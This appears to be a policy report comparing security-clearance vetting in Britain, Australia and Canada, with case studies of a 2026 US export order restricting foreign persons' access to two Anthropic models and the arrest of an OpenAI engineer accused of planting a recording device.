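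Comparisons of vetting times between countries depend on the measure used. In the United States, Top Secret clearances took an average of 243 days in 2026, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. The US vetting agency used to emphasise its fastest cases, so the new average looks worse than the old figures even where processing times have not changed. Britain reports the share of cases that finish on time, and Australia reports the median time.

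### Australian targets and results

AGSVA's *Service Level Charter* (2023) set the targets for 2023–24, which AGSVA still uses. They are medians in business days for routine cases. The next table compares them with the results AGSVA published on 26 November 2026.

| Level | Target median | Last 12 months | Financial year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| NV1 | 70 | 70 | 53 |
| NV2 | 100 | 105 | 75 |
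| PV | 180 | 184 | 116 |
| Priority PV | 90 | 84 | 82 |

Over the last 12 months AGSVA met its targets for NV1 and priority PV and narrowly missed the others. The last column is hard to interpret because AGSVA introduces it as data for 2026–27 but labels it 2025–26. Vetting has become much faster if the column covers the months since July 2026, but has slowed if it covers the previous financial year. The 12-month figures are safer for planning. The median for PV was 184 business days, so half of the applicants waited more than eight months.

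AGSVA was on time at every level in 2020–21 despite a 14.5 per cent rise in demand, according to its *Annual Update 2020–21* (2021). AGSVA's difficulties followed the launch of a new computer system, myClearance, in November 2022. ANAO found that Defence had cut testing short, run some tests in parallel that should have been run in sequence, and transferred the old data badly. AGSVA completed 3,690 PV cases in 2021–22 and 2,555 in 2022–23. The total across all levels hardly changed, so either the new system disrupted the most complicated cases most or something else was also slowing PV down.

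Like UKSV, AGSVA put off its periodic reviews. It paused them in November 2022 and planned to restart them in stages from about September 2023. In 2024, Defence told the auditors that AGSVA was again consistently meeting its timeframes and had completed more than 75,000 clearances in 2023–24. But by then Defence had dropped the plan for myClearance to monitor clearance holders continuously. Such monitoring would have made delays to the reviews less dangerous.

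### Applicants who have lived abroad

No published processing times in any of the three countries appear to separate applicants by where they have lived. However, the agencies' counting methods tend to keep cases with difficult foreign backgrounds out of the headline figures.

UKSV measures its targets in net days, which exclude time when a case is with a third party outside its control. This would presumably exclude time spent waiting for a foreign police force, so if the police took four months to reply, an applicant could wait six months while UKSV recorded two. Patricia Dreghorn, then UKSV's chief executive, told MPs that British departments and agencies held all the information UKSV needed, including on people with a history abroad, but she would not discuss the residence rules in public. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, acknowledged that times vary with "the complexity of an individual's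 background" but gave no figures.

In Australia, AGSVA's targets explicitly exclude complex cases. The category covers applications that raise a security concern, need an additional external check or a more detailed assessment, or are delayed for reasons beyond AGSVA's control. Time spent abroad does not by itself make a case complex, but it often leads to extra checks. Employee D, the Australian back from California, might remain a routine case if the American referees reply promptly. Employee C's years in Iran would probably make a PV application complex. So would Employee E's need for a citizenship waiver, because the charter lists waiting for a waiver as an example of a delay outside AGSVA's control.

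Australia's AGSVA also starts counting processing time only once it has verified a complete application. It allows 30 business days for the applicant to submit the forms and for its staff to check them. An applicant who has to track down a landlord in Bangalore may well need longer.

In Canada, service standards apply only after an applicant has collected any required foreign certificates, which may take months. Khaled Ibrahim's wait of more than three years was exceptional, but a lab with many recent migrants should expect its average wait to be well above the national average.

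### What delay does to an employer

An employer can make an offer conditional on clearance, or hire the person at once and wait for it. A conditional offer puts little burden on the employer, but the candidate must wait months to learn whether they have the job, and someone with machine-learning skills will have other offers. The Institute for Government finds that vetting is often the main cause of delay when civil servants change posts, but they are still paid while they wait.

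British officials and MPs disagreed about whether good candidates were giving up. DV cancellations were 19 per cent higher in April to November 2022 than in the same months of 2021, and UKSV told the auditors that people most likely cancelled because they had found another job. Hencke (2023) reported that the delays were putting off the best candidates. But Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, had examined two months of cancellations and found that most were renewals for existing staff who were moving on or retiring. Cancellations had also risen no faster than the caseload. By his figures, only 147 new applicants dropped out in October and November 2022. The figures don't count people who heard about the wait and never accepted the job, who are probably the larger loss for employers that compete with technology firms.

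Hiring first avoids that problem but leaves the employer paying people who cannot do the intended work. In Defence Connect's 2023 article *Defence industry in 'holding pattern' on security clearance backlog*, a contractor said that clearances for some team members had taken about nine months, and that newcomers to the industry could not join their programmes until then. The delays had not yet affected the contractor's projects, but could have if the work had expanded. A lab is better placed than a pure defence firm because its engineers can work on commercial models while they wait. The delay hurts a lab more if it hired the engineers specifically for a government contract, or if the contract is short, since a consultant whom a ministry needs for six months is of little use if the clearance takes five.

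Government agencies have the same trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was trying to recruit 1,900 people by 2029, according to InnovationAus' *Security clearance issues threaten ASD's REDSPICE workforce boost*. Rachel Noble, then its head, told senators that the myClearance problems had left the agency "not in as strong a position" as it might have been.

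Many employers respond by looking for people who already hold a clearance. AEY's *What cleared actually costs*, a guide from an Australian recruiter, estimates that accepting uncleared but eligible citizens makes the pool of candidates about five times larger, but that employers then pay six to fifteen months of salary before these hires can do the whole job. AEY gives no data for either figure and has an interest in the subject, so they are rough guides at best. During its backlog, UKSV itself borrowed staff from the tax authority and looked to the military police, partly because they had already been vetted. The preference for cleared staff works against eligible migrants who have not been in the country long enough for anyone to have sponsored them for a clearance.

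Vetting queues also encourage poaching. The first employer has to wait for the clearance and, in Australia, pays the fee, which for PV was A$15,280 in 2023–24. AGSVA lists no charge for moving a clearance to a new sponsor, so a competitor that needs the same level can offer a newly cleared engineer a higher salary and still save money. There are no good figures on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear, and it gives firms a reason to let another employer get engineers cleared first.

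### The cost of 40 people waiting

Suppose an Australian lab hires 40 engineers for a project that requires PV, and that:

- each waits exactly 180 business days, the target median;
- each costs the lab A$250,000 a year in salary and overheads, or A$1,000 for each of 250 working days;
- the lab employs all of them from the first day, and nobody leaves.

Forty people who each wait 180 working days for clearance wait 7,200 working days in total, or nearly 29 years of one person's work. How much work is lost depends on what they can do without the clearance.

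| Value of their other work, as a share of their cost | Net cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | A$7.2 million |
| Half | A$3.6 million |
| Four-fifths | A$1.44 million |

The vetting fees, at A$611,200 for all 40, are smaller than the lowest of these figures. Senior researchers at a frontier lab cost far more than A$250,000 a year, which raises the totals in proportion. If the project needed only NV1, which takes a median of 70 days, the first figure would fall to A$2.8 million, so asking for a higher clearance than the work requires is expensive.

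The assumptions are generous to the vetting agency. Adding the 30 days allowed for forms raises the first figure to A$8.4 million. The total cost also depends on the average wait, which a few very long cases can push well above the median. If the average were 220 days, the 40 engineers would cost A$8.8 million even without the time for forms.

A median clearance time is also a poor guide to when a whole team will be ready. If each engineer has an even chance of being cleared by day 180, and the cases are independent, the chance that all five members of a team are cleared by then is one in 32. For the whole group of 40 it is practically zero. A manager should therefore plan projects so that whoever is cleared first can start without waiting for the rest.

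### The effect of 2,000 applications from labs

Now suppose that a government decides that 2,000 lab employees need clearances and their applications arrive at once. The time needed to work off the extra cases is:

time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − new arrivals)

For DV, UKSV's output in December 2022 suggests a capacity of about 2,000 cases a month. Average intake is 17,900 a year, or about 1,500 a month, which leaves room for about 500 more. At that rate, the 2,000 lab cases would take four months to process. This estimate depends heavily on ordinary demand, as the table shows. The Australian row uses output from PV's best recent year, 2020–21, when AGSVA completed 3,788 cases, and assumes a normal intake of 275 a month.

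| Clearance | Capacity per month | Other arrivals per month | Months to clear 2,000 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV, average demand | 2,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| DV, high demand | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10 |
| DV, demand equal to capacity | 2,000 | 2,000 | Never |
| PV | 315 | 275 | 50 |

Each applicant's added wait would be shorter than the periods in the table, which show how long the disruption would last as new applicants kept joining a slowly shrinking queue. If UKSV took cases strictly in order, someone who applied just after the labs would have 2,000 more cases ahead of them, which is one month's work. For PV, the added wait would be more than six months. The PV figures are only a historical illustration, because ASIO now handles new clearances at that level and its capacity is not public.

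Lab cases might also need more work than average. If a typical applicant with foreign residence took twice as much of an officer's time, 2,000 applications would take as much time as 4,000 average ones, and the figure in the first row would become eight months. UKSV could add staff, but it would have to recruit, vet and train them first. It plans its budget from forecasts made the previous October, so a new rule for labs could easily arrive after the year's staffing was settled.

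The effect on the queue depends mostly on the level of clearance. UKSV receives about 164,700 requests a year for CTC and SC, so 2,000 more would be less than five days' intake. A government could probably vet lab staff at SC without much effect on other applicants, but to do the same at DV it would first have to pay for more vetting officers.

### Ways to shorten the wait

UKSV lets each customer mark up to 3 per cent of its requests as priority cases. Before April 2022, it aimed to finish 95 per cent of these within 10 days for CTC and SC and within 30 days for DV. It then lowered the target to 90 per cent. In Australia, priority PV clearances take a median of 84 business days, less than half the ordinary median, and AGSVA requires sponsors to show an "exceptional business need".

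Priority lanes change the order of the queue without adding capacity, so other applicants wait longer. During the war in Ukraine and the shortage of airport staff, UKSV prioritised 13.2 per cent of CTC and SC cases, which Dreghorn told MPs was not sustainable. The priority allowance for DV, three per cent of average demand, is about 540 cases a year across government. Two thousand lab employees would fill it nearly four times over and take places from the departments it is meant for.

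Interim access lets people start work before vetting is finished. In Australia, a sponsor may give someone temporary access to material up to SECRET without a clearance, after assessing the risk, and to TOP SECRET if the person already holds NV1. AGSVA warns in its charter that this is not meant for the routine, rapid hiring of staff. Canada's four-month limit serves a similar purpose. The danger is that the person sees secrets before the checks are complete, and will still know them if the checks go badly. This danger is greatest for people whose background takes longest to verify, who are also the ones an employer would most like to start early. Supervising them and giving them access to only a few documents at a time reduces the potential damage, but may leave an engineer with little useful work.

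Transferring an existing clearance avoids repeating an investigation. Australian sponsors can take over a clearance at the same level after confirming it with AGSVA, but a lapsed foreign clearance requires new vetting. In Britain, departments made their own clearance decisions, which made transfers harder. By early 2023 UKSV was deciding about 70 per cent of clearances centrally and aimed for 96 or 97 per cent. Its wider reform programme also included portable clearances, but the government later abandoned the programme, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme*.

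A transferred clearance is only as reliable as the last check on its holder. If the agency has postponed the renewal and the manager never sent in the annual form, the new employer may be relying on an investigation from eight years ago. Central decisions also make transfers less reliable, because a mistake that would once have affected one department now affects every later job the person takes. Before accepting a transfer, a sponsor should ask when the agency last reviewed the person and whether it attached any conditions.

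## The June 2026 US order barring foreign persons from two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs export controls, barred foreign persons from Anthropic's two most advanced models within hours. The order lasted 18 days and covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Clearances played no part, and nobody assessed the people affected individually, whereas a vetting agency examines people one at a time and may take most of a year over each.

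### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite a risk that the models would reach military intelligence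 users in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, and its later tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. Neither account involves any action by a foreign employee. The order affected Anthropic's staff because Commerce used a body of law that treats a foreigner in San Francisco much like a customer abroad.

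### How showing something to a colleague becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations control civilian goods and know-how that could have military uses. They call the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer at a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company needs a licence if sending the design there would require one.

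The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected groups, which include refugees and people with asylum. It covers everyone else, from students to diplomats, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Employers do not always need a licence to share technology with the people it covers, because some technology needs none for most countries and some qualifies for an exception.

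When a person has ties to two foreign countries, the status they acquired last usually determines which country they are counted under, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. An engineer born in Iran who later became Canadian would normally count as Canadian. If the person's status is uncertain, officials look at their family, professional, financial and employment ties, which is the closest the rule comes to vetting.

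A foreign employee's country ordinarily matters a great deal. The June letter applied regardless of country, so Anthropic needed a licence for a British employee just as it did for a Chinese one.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. It also avoids much of the usual discussion within government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

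### Eighteen days

NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic executives had less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An email address and a payment card do not show whether a customer is a US citizen or has a green card.

Anthropic could have identified the foreign persons among its own staff more easily, because US employers must check every new employee's right to work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered foreign national employees, and Just Security reports that the company kept them from using the models. Anthropic did not announce how many people this affected, or whether American staff kept internal access. If American staff did keep access, teams had to divide their work by immigration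 status; otherwise, the whole company lost its best models for a time.

A rumour spread that one well-known foreign-born researcher could no longer use his own work. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* found that he had a green card and was exempt. Anthropic managers' explanations changed several times over the first week, and one employee asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

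Other labs worried that they would be next. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to reporting by The Information as summarised in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and legal authority, and whether he planned similar orders for other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

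Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. This sequence suggests that officials were not mainly worried about the staff.

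A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. The letter expressly covered deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reported that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these published conditions concerned employee vetting. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

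### Was the order lawful?

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Commerce would have had to show that letting someone use a model over the internet "releases" the technology behind it. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

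Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can acquire much of the model's ability by training its own model on enough of those answers, a technique known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export when the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code one.

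The choice of regulation was also strange. Lutnick cited a provision on military intelligence that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but used it to require licences for foreigners from every country.

These objections are stronger for customers than for employees. Someone who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. An order limited to weights would affect lab staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. It would be easier to defend in court than the June order, and would probably cause less protest because customers' service would not change. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

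The government is still open to using export controls this way. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release.

### Employees A to E under the order

The table applies the wording of the 12 June letter, with the United States as the host country. "Exempt" means Anthropic could lawfully have given the person access without a licence, whether or not it did.

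| Employee | Foreign person in the US? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: Indian, on a work visa | Yes | Cut off |
| B: Chinese, permanent resident | No | Exempt |
| C: American and Iranian | No | Exempt |
| D: American, back for one year | No | Exempt |
| E: American, US Top Secret clearance | No | Exempt |

Only Employee A would have lost access. The letter made no exception for five years at an American university or a spotless record. A would have needed a green card, and Indian citizens who apply through an employer often wait more than a decade for one. A would have become eligible to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and Fable 5 on 30 June.

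Lutnick said he feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but his order did not cover Chinese citizens with green cards, whatever their ties to China. It therefore did not apply to Employee B, whose Chinese citizenship would rule out even the lowest clearance in Australia. Employee C's Iranian passport also made no difference.

E is an American in their home country, so a fairer comparison is a British security specialist with Developed Vetting who has spent three years in California on a work visa. The order would have cut off the specialist along with A, even though a close US ally had investigated the specialist thoroughly.

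The letter covered places outside the United States as well as people. If all five had worked in a London office, Anthropic would have needed a licence for each of them, including E, because giving them the model there counted as sending it abroad.

### An export order compared with a clearance

A security clearance grants access to individuals after checks, whereas the June order removed access from everyone with a certain legal status. Vetting for the highest clearances takes months, and Anthropic had less than an hour and a half to carry out the order. A government that believes a model is dangerous today cannot wait for a vetting agency to interview several hundred engineers.

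The order was cruder than security vetting, in which officers can consider individual circumstances such as a parent in Shanghai or a large debt. Affected employees also had no chance to respond to it. Canadian officials must interview an applicant before refusing a clearance, but a foreign engineer at Anthropic had no allegation to rebut and had to wait while the company and the government negotiated.

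That had one advantage for the engineer. A refused clearance is a judgment about a person and can damage a career, but the export order was not a judgment of anyone's character. Commerce also reversed it for the whole group with one letter.

The order also applied more broadly than the clearance systems of Britain, Australia and Canada normally do. A lab can avoid those systems by turning down classified work, but Anthropic had no such option because the order applied to its own product.

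### Khawam and Schnabel's alternative

Some officials had already considered a permanent version of the bar. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that the administration discussed barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models but left the idea out of an early June executive order because of industry objections.

There is a serious case for such a limit. An employer can check immigration status in minutes but has little means of finding out whether a foreign state is threatening an employee's family. AI also makes leaks harder to contain. In most industries a company can restrict the files that hold its secrets, but an unreleased model with few safeguards may produce controlled information for anyone who asks the right question. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon could reveal such information to the person running it.

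Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel replied to this case in July 2026, in the Just Security article on vetting foreign talent. They accept that the danger is real but argue that labs can manage it with technology control plans, which defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades. A plan sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. It covers physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment. For AI labs, Khawam and Schnabel would add a log of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a record of opened files would not include information that a model had just generated.

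The depth of vetting would depend on an employee's access. For the most sensitive roles, labs would adapt the criteria for US government clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and keep checking people after they start. Vetting for these roles would be much like a clearance, except that the lab would make the decision. Congress could make such checks easier by overriding California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

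Nationality would still matter in some cases. Existing exceptions allow nationals of partner countries to receive certain controlled technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A lab would have to apply for a licence for each such employee, submit a résumé and keep the person away from the controlled work until it received a decision. For military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to exclude these employees from some weapons-related tests, though not from models in general.

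Their scheme would probably also bring nationality back indirectly, through the "substantive contacts" test it borrows from arms-export rules. Those contacts can include continuing contact with a country's nationals, and almost anyone who grew up in China has relatives there. If labs applied the test mechanically, they would exclude many of the people it is meant to keep. The outcome would depend largely on whether reviewers distinguished a weekly call to a parent from a tie to a state laboratory.

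Even a good control plan would not have protected Anthropic in June, because the government's letter made no exception for vetted staff. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want the government to publish its criteria in advance. They also warn that a general bar would drive researchers abroad, and point to Chinese recruitment programmes. Their warning is plausible, but the order lasted only 18 days, which is too short to test it.

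### The standards due in January 2027

The next official document that could address staff vetting is a set of minimum standards for labs' internal controls. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House expects them by 31 January 2027. They follow from the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September.

It is not yet known whether the standards will cover vetting, and no text appears to be public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* refers to four layers of oversight. Neither article mentions employees' backgrounds. "Internal controls" could reasonably include rules about who may handle model weights, but could equally mean tests of the models.

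*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the AI industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Companies that recruit worldwide would presumably prefer graded vetting to a limit based on nationality. Even if they adopted graded vetting as a voluntary standard, Commerce could still send another letter.

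## The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI and what vetting rules would have caught

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June would not have covered him. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

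### The alleged recording device

The main public account is the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan, 35, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September, staff found a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, in a room where meetings often covered unreleased research, business plans and dealings with government. The device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

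Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post based on the local US Attorney's press release, gives further allegations. On 5 October Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, ID and a second, similar device. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that prosecutors accuse him of using his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder that would run continuously, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card.

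If prosecutors can prove all this, they will have a strong case that he planted the device, but they may not be able to explain why. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The offence includes attempts and does not require a foreign customer, so even a conviction might not establish who the recordings were for.

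OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Moon (2026) reported on 24 November, in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, that prosecutors have since alleged he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. Both statements may be true, because a company has many confidential files besides its weights, code and customer data.

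### The Saudi contacts and the bail decision

Prosecutors described the Saudi connection in a memo of 18 October asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes the memo. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. In May 2026 this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, about an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

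He had booked his family one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

The engineer's lawyers have an innocent explanation for much of this. They say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). They also say that the military official is an in-law of his wife. One of them said the engineer was "proud" to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

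The messages, if authentic, show that a well-connected Saudi was trying to recruit Alfozan. Recruiting an engineer is legal, and American labs routinely recruit from each other. The published messages contain no request that he record anything or hand over a file.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse has considered the evidence twice, both times only to decide whether Alfozan should be held in custody. On 19 October he ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay the entire bond, which worried Tse because a defendant loses little by fleeing if a government pays the bond.

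On 24 November Tse reversed himself and ordered Alfozan's release. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), an AFP report, says Alfozan must pay half of a $1 million bond, with three long-term friends guaranteeing the rest, wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Tse was describing what the government had shown by then, and his remark does not clear Alfozan of spying or of the charge he faces. Prosecutors have said he could face "additional serious charges".

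### Alfozan's record under the three national systems

The Washington Post reported on 15 October that Alfozan held a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade before he joined OpenAI. His lawyers put the total at 15 years, including study at MIT and Berkeley, and say he became a permanent resident in 2020.

Suppose he had the same history in Britain, Australia or Canada, and a sponsor wanted to clear him when he started the job in July 2025. The table shows whether the current formal rules would have let him apply.

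| Country | SECRET | TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes, with more than ten years of residence |
| Australia | No, without citizenship or a waiver | No, without citizenship or a waiver |
| Canada | Yes | No, without citizenship |

Even Britain's longest residency requirement would not have excluded him. Canada's ten-year background check for Secret would have caused little trouble, since he would have spent the whole period in the country. Only the citizenship rules would have excluded him, and probably not for long. With the same dates, he could have applied for citizenship in Australia in about 2021 and in Canada in about 2022, assuming few long absences, so he could well have been a citizen of either country before the lab hired him. American law generally makes permanent residents wait five years for citizenship, and his naturalisation interview was due in November 2026.

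All this assumes that the job required a clearance. According to 凤凰网, Alfozan worked in a product team, and there is no public evidence that he handled classified material. In any of the three countries, his employer would probably have had no reason or right to request a clearance for him.

### What an interview or a financial check could have found

For SC, British officers would have relied mostly on records, and nothing now public suggests that his records would have raised concerns. The DV interview would have given them a much better chance of finding a problem.

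Whether vetting would have caught the contact with the Saudi royal depends largely on when it began. Prosecutors date the messages to "throughout 2025 and 2026", so he may already have been in touch with this person when he joined OpenAI in July 2025. If he had mentioned the contact, a vetting officer would have wanted to know how they met, what they discussed and whether there was a job on offer. Mentioning it need not have led to refusal, since the Saudi royal family has thousands of members, many of them in business, and a disclosed friendship is less worrying than a hidden one. The officer might have recommended clearance with a follow-up review.

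If he had not mentioned the friendship, the officer might never have found out about it. Vetting does not normally include reading an applicant's private messages. The British record checks would not ordinarily include the military official either, because they extend only as far as parents-in-law. Referees might have known about the friendship, but applicants choose most of their own referees.

A financial review would probably have found few problems. Ortutay and Marcelo report that he had about $1 million in an American investment account and at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. An officer would have asked about the foreign accounts, but these are common among people who grew up abroad, and no one has publicly accused him of having debts or unexplained income.

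The most suspicious alleged events, the May 2026 exchange and the installation, came ten months and more than fourteen months after he was hired. Initial vetting could not have found either, though a later check might have found the exchange. An employee discussing a job with a foreign royal ought to mention it on Britain's annual DV appraisal form, but holders and managers have often skipped the form, and someone who meant harm could leave it out.

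OpenAI estimates that its staff found the device about two days after it was installed, and camera footage then helped to identify a suspect. These measures work the same way regardless of an employee's nationality. If the allegations are true, the measures did not keep an unauthorised person out of the room, which suggests that a better lock might have helped more than a security clearance.

The public does not know what checks OpenAI made before it hired Alfozan. No one can know how he would have answered a vetting officer, or whether he had any plan then to do what prosecutors now allege.

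### Linwei Ding and the Twitter employees

Other cases have got further in court. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres in May 2022. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he took a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at Google's entrance so that he seemed to be at work. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

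Even Australia's citizenship rule would not have stopped Ding, because work on Google's commercial chips would not have required a clearance there. A check at hiring would have come three years before the thefts. An annual declaration of outside jobs would have been more likely to catch him, if someone had verified it. Outside work can show up in company records and investor presentations, which are easier to find than evidence of what someone intends.

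For comparison, a rule reserving jobs for American citizens would have excluded only one of the two Twitter employees whom American prosecutors accused of working for Saudi Arabia. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* says that Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah gave Saudi officials private information about the kingdom's critics. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2019) reported, a third man recruited them to use their employee credentials, so they already worked at Twitter when he recruited them. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen and left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could try him. Abouammo was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

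Prosecutors have also charged three engineers in San Jose with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, alleges that confidential data went to unauthorised places, including Iran.

These cases all come from one part of California, where immigrants hold a large share of engineering jobs, and they became famous because they involve foreign states. Nobody can use them to estimate how much more or less likely a foreign engineer is to steal.

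### Who commits these offences

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), the best-known study of American spies, was done for the US Defense Department and covers cases from 1947 to 2007. Among those who began spying after 1990, 35 per cent were naturalised citizens, compared with around 5 per cent of the population. But the study includes only American citizens, so a citizenship requirement would have excluded none of the spies in it. About 37 per cent of the post-1990 group had no clearance, and the rest had been vetted.

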